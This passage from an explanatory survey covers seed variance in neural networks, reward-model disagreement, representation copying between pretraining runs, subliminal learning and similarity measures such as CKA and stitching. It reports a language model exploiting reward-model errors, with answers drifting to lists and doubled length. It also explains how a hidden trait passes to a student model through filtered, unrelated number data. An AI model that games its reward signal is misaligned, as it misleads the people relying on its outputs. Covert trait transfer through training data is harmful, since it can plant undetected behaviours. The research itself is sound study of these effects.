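| Inference (RTE) | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that starting weights and data order contribute about equally. Their paper does not give each source's share of the variance, but it can be calculated by squaring their figures. On the paraphrase task, 0.058² is about 90% of 0.061², so consistent differences between starting weights account for only about 10% of the variance. The same calculation gives about 6% for data order. The rest, more than four-fifths, comes from the interaction between the two and any noise that neither seed controlled. This remainder is similar on the inference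 task and about two-thirds on the grammar task. The figures for film reviews are rounded too heavily for this calculation.

Some seeds were still better than others. One set of starting weights ranked first on two of the four tasks, second on one and third on the other, which would be unlikely if the weights made no difference. Dodge and colleagues also compared the best and worst seeds for each source of variation and found significant differences on all four tasks. That test overstates the evidence, because even if all 25 seeds were equally good, the best and worst would often look different when picked after seeing the results.

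Much of the variation on the three small tasks came from runs that failed partway through training and ended up scoring about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. The worst seeds led to this failure more often.

### How small a change is enough

The experiment in which Summers and Dinneen minimally changed a single weight was part of a design that varies one source at a time. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 100 times for each source while holding the others constant:

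| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the GPU software | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Varying all four sources together gives a standard deviation of 0.26 points, and varying any one of them alone gives nearly as much. If the sources contributed separately, their variances would add up and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47 points. In the crossed design, this means almost all of the variance comes from interactions between the sources. Fixing the starting weights does little to determine the result, because any other difference in the run is enough to change it.

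In one pair of runs, a change of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in a single weight led to an accuracy gap of 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The change altered the path of training, but the final networks were about equally accurate, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

When Summers and Dinneen made one-bit changes to linear models, which have no hidden layers, no test predictions changed. The loss surface of a linear model is shaped like a single bowl, so training reaches the same lowest point from any starting point. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. The effect was weaker on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where runs that differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30% of the images and runs that differed in every source disagreed on 0.56%.

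### Reward models with shared or different pretraining seeds

The experiments above don't show whether differences from pretraining survive fine-tuning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models, networks that score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to produce higher-scoring ones. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Given a prompt $x$, its scores $r$ imply a probability that people prefer answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$:

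$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change how well the model fits the data. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this freedom with a small penalty that keeps the scores near zero, so any remaining disagreement between models must come from something else.

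They pretrained T5, a Google language model, with five seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five seeds for each task. The pretraining seed set both the starting weights and the sample of text. To test the reward models, they generated several answers to a prompt and had each model pick the best. Pairs of models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often than pairs that did not. The table shows the results for summarizing online posts, with 16 candidate summaries:

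| Size (number of weights) | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Same pick, shared pretraining run | Same pick, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Random picks would agree 6% of the time. Larger models did not agree more. Among models with the same pretraining run, agreement fell with size, so the fine-tuning seed affected larger models more.

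Eisenstein and colleagues describe these models as agreeing in-distribution, but they show only that the models had similar accuracy. Models that are each wrong on 29% of pairs could still disagree on many pairs, as Jiang and colleagues' classifiers did. Picking the best of many candidates also makes disagreement more likely, because a tiny difference in scores can change which one is picked. Neither problem affects the gap in agreement between models with the same pretraining run and models with different ones, because both groups were tested on the same prompts with the same number of candidates.

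The disagreement matters because choosing the answer a reward model scores highest also selects for that model's mistakes. With 64 candidate summaries, the largest reward models scored their own picks 2.88 on average. Models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs scored them 2.35. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to maximise one reward model's score, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank its answers, especially across pretraining runs.

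Averaging several reward models helps if their mistakes differ. The summaries picked by one of the largest models beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The rate rose to 87.3% when the scores of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed were averaged, and to 90.0% with five that differed in their pretraining seed.

All the reward models shared some mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, using either the average of five reward models or three of those models individually. In each case, roughly 50% of its answers were written as lists, up from about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries also doubled in length. Averaging cannot remove such mistakes, because the reward models learn the same wrong preference from every seed.

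### 278 pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues had only five pretraining seeds at each size. Yang and Park (2026), in the preprint *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used 278, which was feasible because the model was tiny and was trained on facts about an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The training data contains seven kinds of geometric fact, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two numbered cities. It doesn't include the cities' coordinates, so the model has to infer something like a map from the relations between them.

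After pretraining, Yang and Park fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in a training example all came from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups, and Yang and Park counted an answer as correct if it was within 10° of the true angle. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. They counted a model as generalizing only if it scored above 0.205, just over the highest score among models that had never seen the two groups together.

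The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but the scores on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50:

| Score on the mixed test | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or above | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| 0.205 or below | 216 |

Most runs therefore failed, and the seven-fold range depends on a few successes. The test on familiar angles did not separate these from the failures, since the median run scored 0.89 on it and many failures did just as well. Pretraining loss did not separate them either. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss scored 0.30 or more on the mixed test, about as many as expected by chance. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss, and the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

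The fine-tuning seed could also cause some of this variation. If $V_P$ is the variance between pretraining runs and $V_F$ is the variance between fine-tuned copies of the same run, the pretraining seed's share is

$$\frac{V_P}{V_P + V_F}$$

Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each and got a share of 89.9%. But they had chosen those seven to cover the whole range, including one of the three best runs. This inflates $V_P$, because extreme runs are much more common among the seven than among all 278. Yang and Park acknowledge this, and they repeated the test with 43 randomly chosen pretraining runs and ten fine-tuning seeds each. The standard deviation between pretraining runs was then 0.036, compared with about 0.13 for the median scores of the original seven, and the share fell to 73.6%. The second estimate is better, and it still shows the pretraining seed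 mattering more than the fine-tuning seed. However, 78% of all runs failed the mixed test, so much of this variance is probably between models that failed.

### Ten initializations crossed with ten data orders

Yang and Park then took ten pretraining runs and pretrained a new model for each of the 90 pairings of one run's starting weights with another run's data order. The ten original runs came from every part of the range of scores, and three had scored 0.30 or more. Of the 90 new models, 14 passed the 0.205 threshold and only two scored 0.30 or more.

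Reusing the starting weights or data order of a good run did not reproduce its success. The starting weights of the best original run averaged 0.15 with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other starting weights. The best new model scored 0.36, higher than the two runs that supplied its starting weights and data order (0.30 and 0.25). Across the ten original runs, a run's score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its starting weights in other combinations, and of 0.02 with the average score of its data order in other combinations.

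Of the 90 new models, 16% passed the threshold, compared with 22% of the original 278, so they look much like new draws from the same pool. This fits the results for BERT and CIFAR-10, where most of the variance was interaction. Smaller consistent effects remain possible, because a correlation calculated from ten points is very imprecise. Each combination was run only once, so the grid can't separate the interaction from noise that the seeds did not control.

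### Copying a representation from one run to another

Yang and Park's explanation is that the seed affects the model's map of its cities, which they read from the activity in the fifth of its six layers. To test this, they first gave some models the right map by adding each city's true coordinates to the network's internal activity throughout training. These models scored 0.90 on average on the mixed test, while models given no coordinates, or the coordinates of other cities, scored 0.17. A correct map is therefore enough for good generalization.

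They then tried to move a map between models. They continued the pretraining of a poor run with an added penalty that pulled its fifth-layer activity towards that of a very good run, the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\big\|^2$$

Here $h_5(x;\theta)$ is the fifth-layer activity of a model with weights $\theta$ on the text $x$. The penalty stayed on during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same poor runs to copy the teacher's predictions of the next token instead of its internal activity. The scores on the mixed test were:

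| Treatment | Poor run A | Poor run B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Copying the teacher's fifth layer | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Copying the outputs brought the predictions closer to the teacher's, and for run B the KL divergence fell from 0.095 to 0.021. Making the output penalty five times stronger raised the scores only to about 0.11. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions on pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn afterwards.

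The treated runs reached only 0.28, well below the teacher, and the penalty had to stay on during fine-tuning. Without it, run A reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and run B reached only 0.10. The teacher had never seen the angle task, so the penalty could not have passed on answers, but the poor run did need constant correction towards the teacher's map.

The runs that scored best under ordinary fine-tuning were not always the best teachers. Yang and Park copied the fifth layer of each of 274 runs into the same poor run, and the results had a correlation of 0.70 with the teachers' own scores. Those scores came from a modified kind of fine-tuning that discourages a model from changing its map. In a smaller test with 29 teachers and three poor runs, the teachers' scores under ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the benefit (a correlation of −0.21). Yang and Park think ordinary fine-tuning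 obscures the comparison because it also reshapes the map.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence of path dependence. Yang and Park pretrained models on statements that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and all 30 fine-tuning runs from these models failed the mixed test. They then trained such models on the missing statements after pretraining and fine-tuned them again, and all 25 runs still failed. Models trained on both kinds of statement together from the start could pass, so the order of the training data can matter even when the data eventually cover the same relations. Copying the fifth layer from a model trained on mixed statements raised the score from 0.08 to 0.32.

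### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the ten seeds of Pythia at 160 million and 410 million weights. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then tested each model on naming the country for 160 people whose city was in the fine-tuning data but whose country was not. With a single fine-tuning seed, the scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger ones.

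At 160 million weights, copying the tenth of 12 layers from a strong seed raised the weakest seed from 0.222 to 0.403. Much of the gain could have come from holding the layer steady, so they also tied the weak model to its own original activity, which gave 0.256. At 410 million weights, they copied layers 20 and 22 of 24 from two teachers into two weak seeds at three penalty strengths. In 22 of the 24 combinations, every copied run scored higher than every control run. As before, copying the outputs left the scores close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, even though teacher and student ended up agreeing on 92% to 96% of next tokens.

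These results are less clean than those from the artificial world. Yang and Park switched to deeper layers and weaker penalties after an earlier attempt with layers 8 and 12 of the larger model failed. They also chose teachers by their scores in the modified fine-tuning. One of the two teachers with 410 million weights scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, as low as any of the ten seeds at that size. The experiment supports the claim that a useful internal state can move between real pretraining runs, but not the claim that ordinary differences between Pythia seeds come mainly from one good or bad representation.

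### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copying outputs failed between Yang and Park's runs, but it can pass on surprising traits when two models share their weights. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything but numbers. A copy of the original model, the student, then trains on the number lists without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now sometimes chooses cats.

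Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation that depends on a shared starting point, and a simplified version takes only a few steps. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights $\theta$, and learning to love cats moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A student that trains to reduce the squared difference takes the step $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

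$$\delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top} J \delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves at least partly in the direction the teacher moved, even when the inputs have nothing to do with cats. If the student started with different weights, its matrix would differ, and the same weight could have a different function, so the overlap would not be guaranteed.

In several experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals with Qwen and OLMo, two families of open models, each serving as teacher to the other. The students chose the teacher's animal about as often as before training, or less often. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from preferences to skills. A Qwen model trained to count letters passed some of that ability to a copy of its base model through answers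 to unrelated questions, raising the copy's score by 16.8 points. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after the same treatment, compared with 9.3% for its control.

These comparisons change everything about the model at once. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the starting weights from the data order, using Pythia models with 160 million weights. They found that the public models meant to differ only in their starting weights did not in fact have different ones, so they trained two replacements. They then ran many students for each combination and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did:

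| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer occurred in every case, far more often than chance would explain, so a shared starting point is not necessary. In Pythia, though, it makes the effect much stronger. Two models that began with the same weights still passed on more of the preference after 143,000 steps on differently ordered data, so pretraining did not erase the influence of the starting weights. That pattern did not hold for OLMo models with a billion weights, where sharing only the training text gave a median gain of 3.4 points and sharing only the starting weights gave 2.1.

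Tang and colleagues also let students learn from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities. Sharing a model with the teacher then gave no consistent advantage, partly because students were learning from the teacher's probabilities for the animal's name. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from the 160-million-weight model to the 410-million-weight one.

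The effect also depends on how researchers fine-tune the student. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared with some settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of all of them, but not with others, and that it disappeared when they trained every weight. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer in Pythia with every weight trained. Nief and colleagues also found that the seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student.

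## Comparing what independent runs represent internally

Yang and Park's copying experiment suggested that two runs can predict almost the same next tokens and still build different internal maps of the same cities. Such a map is a representation, a pattern of internal activity that encodes an input. If separate runs generally arrive at the same representations, what a researcher learns by analyzing one run should hold for the others. Otherwise, runs with equal scores may be solving the task in different ways. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about this, partly because they use different criteria for sameness.

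### Why comparing weights directly fails

A small network with two hidden units computes

$$f(x) = v_1\,\sigma(w_1 \cdot x) + v_2\,\sigma(w_2 \cdot x)$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the units' incoming weights, $v_1$ and $v_2$ their outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. If the two units trade places and take their weights with them, the two terms of the sum change order and the output stays the same. Two runs could therefore compute exactly the same function and still differ at every position in their weight lists.

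In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier from different starting weights. The first layer has 96 units, which can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways. Training doesn't push two runs towards the same order, so unit 5 of one run has no special relation to unit 5 of another.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that runs can differ by more than the order of their units. Suppose a layer's activity $X$ passes through the weights $W$, so that the next layer receives $XW$. If an invertible matrix $A$ mixes the units' activity and the next weights undo the mixing, the next layer still receives $XA \cdot A^{-1}W = XW$. Training can't mix units this freely, because each unit applies $\sigma$ to its own input, but one run may still keep a piece of information in a single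 unit while another spreads it over several. Every measure of similarity has to ignore some such changes and count others as real differences.

### Pairing up neurons

The strictest way to compare two networks ignores only the order of their units. Li and colleagues recorded the activity of every unit on the ImageNet validation photographs and calculated the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the same layer of another. They then paired the units in two ways. The first matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if that counterpart was already matched to another unit. The second required the matches to be one-to-one.

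The four networks scored between 58.65% and 58.84%, but some of their units matched much better than others. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers. Where the two ways of pairing disagreed, the one-to-one pairs were often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to describe faces while the other uses five, leaving one unit with no real partner. They concluded that different runs learn the same small groups of directions in activity space, but not the same individual units within a group.

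Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did the same for language models, using five of Stanford's repeated GPT-2 runs at each of two sizes. They compared each neuron in one run with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens. A neuron can find a fairly good partner by luck among so many candidates, so they also compared it with randomly mixed versions of the other run's layers. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

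$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}\Big)$$

where $\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of run $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is the same quantity for the mixed layers. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, or 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million weights but was 4.2% in the smaller GPT-2, a difference that surprised Gurnee and colleagues. Many of the universal neurons had a clear function. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, another responded to medical text, and another made years between 1700 and 2050 less likely as the next token. A neuron with a close match in one run usually had one in all the others. For universal neurons, the correlation with the closest match differed by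 only about 0.1 on average between the best and worst of the four comparison runs.

The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, for which Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled choice. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five smaller models through training and tried three cut-offs:

| Training step | Universal if excess is above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
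|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons rises slowly during training. Over 80% of the neurons that are universal at one checkpoint remain so at the next, and more than 90% do in the last layers.

Nandan and colleagues also tested whether the shared, or "universal", neurons matter by setting their output to zero. This changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing the other neurons did. Zeroing universal neurons had a much larger effect in the first layer than in other layers. Taken literally, the comparison means the model hardly needs some 95% of its neurons, which is hard to believe of a trained network. The result needs an independent check before anyone concludes that runs share the neurons that most affect their predictions.

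A neuron with no match in another run may still carry information that the runs share, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these responses with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. According to Nandan and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found with this method that the features of different language models aligned significantly.

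An autoencoder also has its own random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied the effect of varying the seed that sets them, so the variation they measured came from the analysis tool and not from the training of the network under study. If two autoencoders trained on one network produce different dictionaries, some of the difference between the dictionaries of two networks must also come from the tool. The crossed designs of the previous section would separate these two sources of variation by using one seed for the network and another for the autoencoder.

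### Three ways to compare whole layers

Other measures compare all the units of a layer at once. Suppose $n$ inputs go through both networks. Let $X$ be a table of the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same for the second network. Both tables have each column's average subtracted.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. Because the sums can use any weights, CCA treats two layers as the same if an invertible linear map turns one into the other.

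Orthogonal alignment allows only rotations and reflections, which leave the distances between inputs unchanged. It finds the rotation that brings $Y$ as close as possible to $X$. One version of the score is

$$\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, never matches units at all. Each network yields a table of how alike it makes every pair of inputs, and CKA compares the two tables. With $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ as the tables,

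$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Rotating a layer or multiplying all its activity by one number doesn't change the score.

The three can be worked out by hand for four pictures: a mouse, a horse, a bicycle and a lorry. Let one feature be +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and another be +1 for large things and −1 for small ones. Run A has a unit that carries the kind of thing at strength 2 and another that carries size at strength 1. Run B has the same two features with the strengths exchanged. In run A, the mouse and the horse have a similarity of 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3, and the mouse and the bicycle −3. In run B these numbers are reversed, so the mouse goes with the bicycle. For CKA,

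$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}$$

and the score is (64 + 64) / (256 + 16) = 0.47.

In a second pair of runs, both networks encode, at strength 10, what kind of thing each item is, but the weak unit, at strength 1, encodes size in one run and colour in the other. The mouse and the lorry are grey, and the other two items are brown.

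| Pair of runs | CCA | Orthogonal alignment | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two features, strengths exchanged | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Same strong feature, different weak feature | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

CCA rates the first pair as more similar, while the other two measures rate the second pair as more similar. The second pair has a CKA of 0.9999, even though one run encodes a feature that the other lacks. If a weak feature determines how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, two runs could have a CKA near 1 and still behave differently on those inputs.

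### Where these measures mislead

Kornblith and colleagues show that CCA can't measure similarity when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. A weighted sum of that many independent columns can reproduce any pattern over the inputs, so CCA finds a perfect match even between tables of random numbers. It also weights all directions equally, however much activity they carry. Two variants address this second problem: SVCCA drops the weak directions, and PWCCA gives them less weight.

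As a test of the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer of another copy was the one at the same depth:

| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA (average correlation) | 1.4% |
| CCA (average squared correlation) | 10.6% |
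| SVCCA (better of two versions) | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA | 99.3% |

So the earlier failures to find matching layers may have been due to the measures used. Every measure did reasonably well on transformers, whose layers all have the same width.

The test shows that CKA can tell a network's layers apart, which is easier than showing that two runs encode the same things. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two runs shared were mainly the ones with the most activity. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, the runs shared only about ten directions. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the labels may account for most of that agreement.

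CKA can also understate similarity. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, imagine adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer. The next layer can ignore them, but CKA falls. They also object that CKA ignores rotations that can matter. Shuffling an image's pixels is a kind of rotation, so it leaves CKA unchanged even though it destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional network needs.

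The number of inputs also matters. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ both contain independent random numbers of variance 1, with $p$ units each. Then $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$ averages $np^2$, and $\|X^\top X\|_F$ and $\|Y^\top Y\|_F$ are each about $\sqrt{np(n+p)}$. CKA comes out at roughly

$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

If their activity were pure noise, two unrelated layers with 1,000 units each would have a centered kernel alignment (CKA) score of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and 0.09 on 10,000. The exact figures for real activity will differ, but a CKA score means little unless we know what unrelated networks would score. Kornblith and colleagues compared their trained networks with untrained ones and found much lower similarity than between trained networks.

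All three measures allow only linear maps between layers. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, argue that two runs may correspond through a nonlinear map. Using the 25 MultiBERTs, they trained an invertible neural network to turn one model's activations into another's. Early layers corresponded better than deep ones, and attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, corresponded better than representations. Their method also recovered a known nonlinear map better than the linear methods did, but the test favoured it because they had generated that map with the same type of network.

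A highly flexible map may find a correspondence between any two systems. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm. They also tested untrained language models with random weights, using an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". A flexible map matched the models to the algorithm with 100% accuracy on the standard test of such matches. These results concern matches between networks and algorithms, but the same problem applies to maps between runs.

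### Stitching two networks together

Bansal and colleagues prefer a practical test, an idea they took from Lenc and Vedaldi. Take two trained networks $A$ and $B$ and freeze their weights. Feed an input through the first $\ell$ layers of $B$, pass the result through one simple trainable layer $s$, and let the remaining layers of $A$ finish the job. The stitching penalty is how much worse this hybrid does than $A$ alone:

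$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the test loss or error rate. Stitching treats two layers as the same if the second network's upper half can use the output of the first network's lower half after a simple conversion.

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, including ResNets of different widths and depths and a vision transformer. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture but different starting weights. The early layers of one could be stitched to the later layers of the other at any layer, with at most about 3 points of extra error. CKA similarity varied for such pairs and could be as low as 0. The result was similar when the two networks had trained on separate sets of photographs. Bansal and colleagues conclude that gradient descent favours solutions with essentially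 the same internal representations, even though very many other solutions would fit the data.

Three points is a rather generous limit, since Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks had an error rate of only 5.6% to begin with. The trainable layer might also make up for a poor representation, so Bansal and colleagues tested this by stitching the lower half of an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, which shows that a simple layer can't compensate in this way. Retraining the whole upper half can, and in one of their tests that method failed to distinguish a trained lower half from a random one.

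Stitching can miss differences between networks that don't matter for the ordinary task, because Bansal and colleagues fit the conversion layer on ordinary training data and measure the penalty on ordinary test data. In the stars-and-moons example, a network that used only shape could stitch perfectly to one whose lower layers carried only position, because either feature gives the right answer in the training pictures. The hybrid might then fail once the stars moved to the other corners. For the BERT copies that scored alike on MNLI but differently on HANS, low penalties on MNLI would be little evidence about their behavior on HANS.

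### Nearly identical outputs can hide different representations

It might seem that two networks with almost the same output probabilities must have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that this does not follow. The last step of a language model or classifier shows how it can fail. The network turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, multiplies it by a fixed list $g(y)$ for each possible answer $y$, and sets

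$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

For any two answers, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is $f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y')\big)$. If two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, these ratios match. As long as the lists $g(y)$ point in enough different directions, one network's $f$ must then be a linear transformation of the other's, and CCA gives the two representations its maximum similarity score.

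This guarantee disappears if the probabilities are only nearly equal. Suppose one classifier gives a photograph of a cat 99.99% for cat, 0.009% for dog and 0.001% for ship, and another swaps the probabilities for dog and ship. The KL divergence is about 0.0002, far below the 0.01 that Fehlauer and colleagues measured between Pythia seeds for "ptions", one of the tokens on which the seeds agree best. But the logarithm of the ratio of dog to ship is +2.2 in one classifier and −2.2 in the other, so one places the cat on the dog side and the other on the ship side. If the two classifiers agree on photographs of dogs and ships, no single linear map can turn one representation into the other. The divergence is small because it weights the differences for dog and ship by their tiny probabilities.

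The theorem shows only that such a mismatch is possible, and how often separate runs have one is an empirical question. Yang and Park's copying experiment suggests that mismatches do occur in practice. The convergence between seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues measured late in training therefore doesn't show whether the seeds also converged internally.

### The same skill in different layers of Pythia

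Researchers can also find the part of each run's model that performs a particular task and compare its location and behaviour across runs. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did this for ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. A head that passes information from "marinated" to "lamb" could help the model identify the intended meaning.

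The models were scored on 504 pairs of sentences, each pair sharing an ambiguous noun. A model's score was the share of the variation in people's ratings of relatedness that was explained by the distance between its representations of the noun in each pair. Pythia with 14 million weights scored 15%, and the version with 410 million scored 52%. People's ratings explained about 64% of the variation in one another's.

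Nine seeds of the smallest model improved in much the same way, with sharp changes at similar checkpoints. In every seed, attention to the clue word grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Reordering can't explain this difference, because a network's layers run in a fixed sequence. Rivière and Trott attribute the split to the starting weights and link it to the two-way splits that Zhao and colleagues found. But a new Pythia seed also changes how the training text is cut, so the data could also be a cause.

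It is unclear whether the head's location affects what it does. Rivière and Trott tested the two main heads of layer 3 in the standard release of the small model. Switching them off, singly or together, removed about a fifth more of the model's score than switching off other heads in that layer. One of the two still found the clue when other words came in between, as in "friendly sort of lamb", while the other mostly attended to whatever came just before. A run that relies on the second kind of head might therefore handle such phrases worse. Rivière and Trott didn't repeat this test across the seeds, so nobody knows whether the two groups of runs differ in this way.

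Larger models may depend less on any one head. In the 410-million-weight model, several heads attended to the clue regardless of its position or part of speech, and switching off six of them had almost no effect. Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function. If so, the location of a single head would be weaker evidence of how the whole model behaves. The clearest comparisons of mechanism come from much smaller networks, where researchers can work out the whole algorithm.

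### Do all good models converge?

Bansal and colleagues describe two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every run is internally unique. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, every successful network learns roughly the same thing. Huh and colleagues (2024) made a broad claim similar to the second scenario, that models converge on shared representations.

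Stitching provides some of the best support for this view. Bansal and colleagues stitched image classifiers trained on labelled photographs to others that had learned their features without labels, and lost at most 5 points of accuracy. Stitching in the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 photographs also improved one trained on 10,000. If the better network had learned fundamentally different features, the weaker one couldn't have used them.

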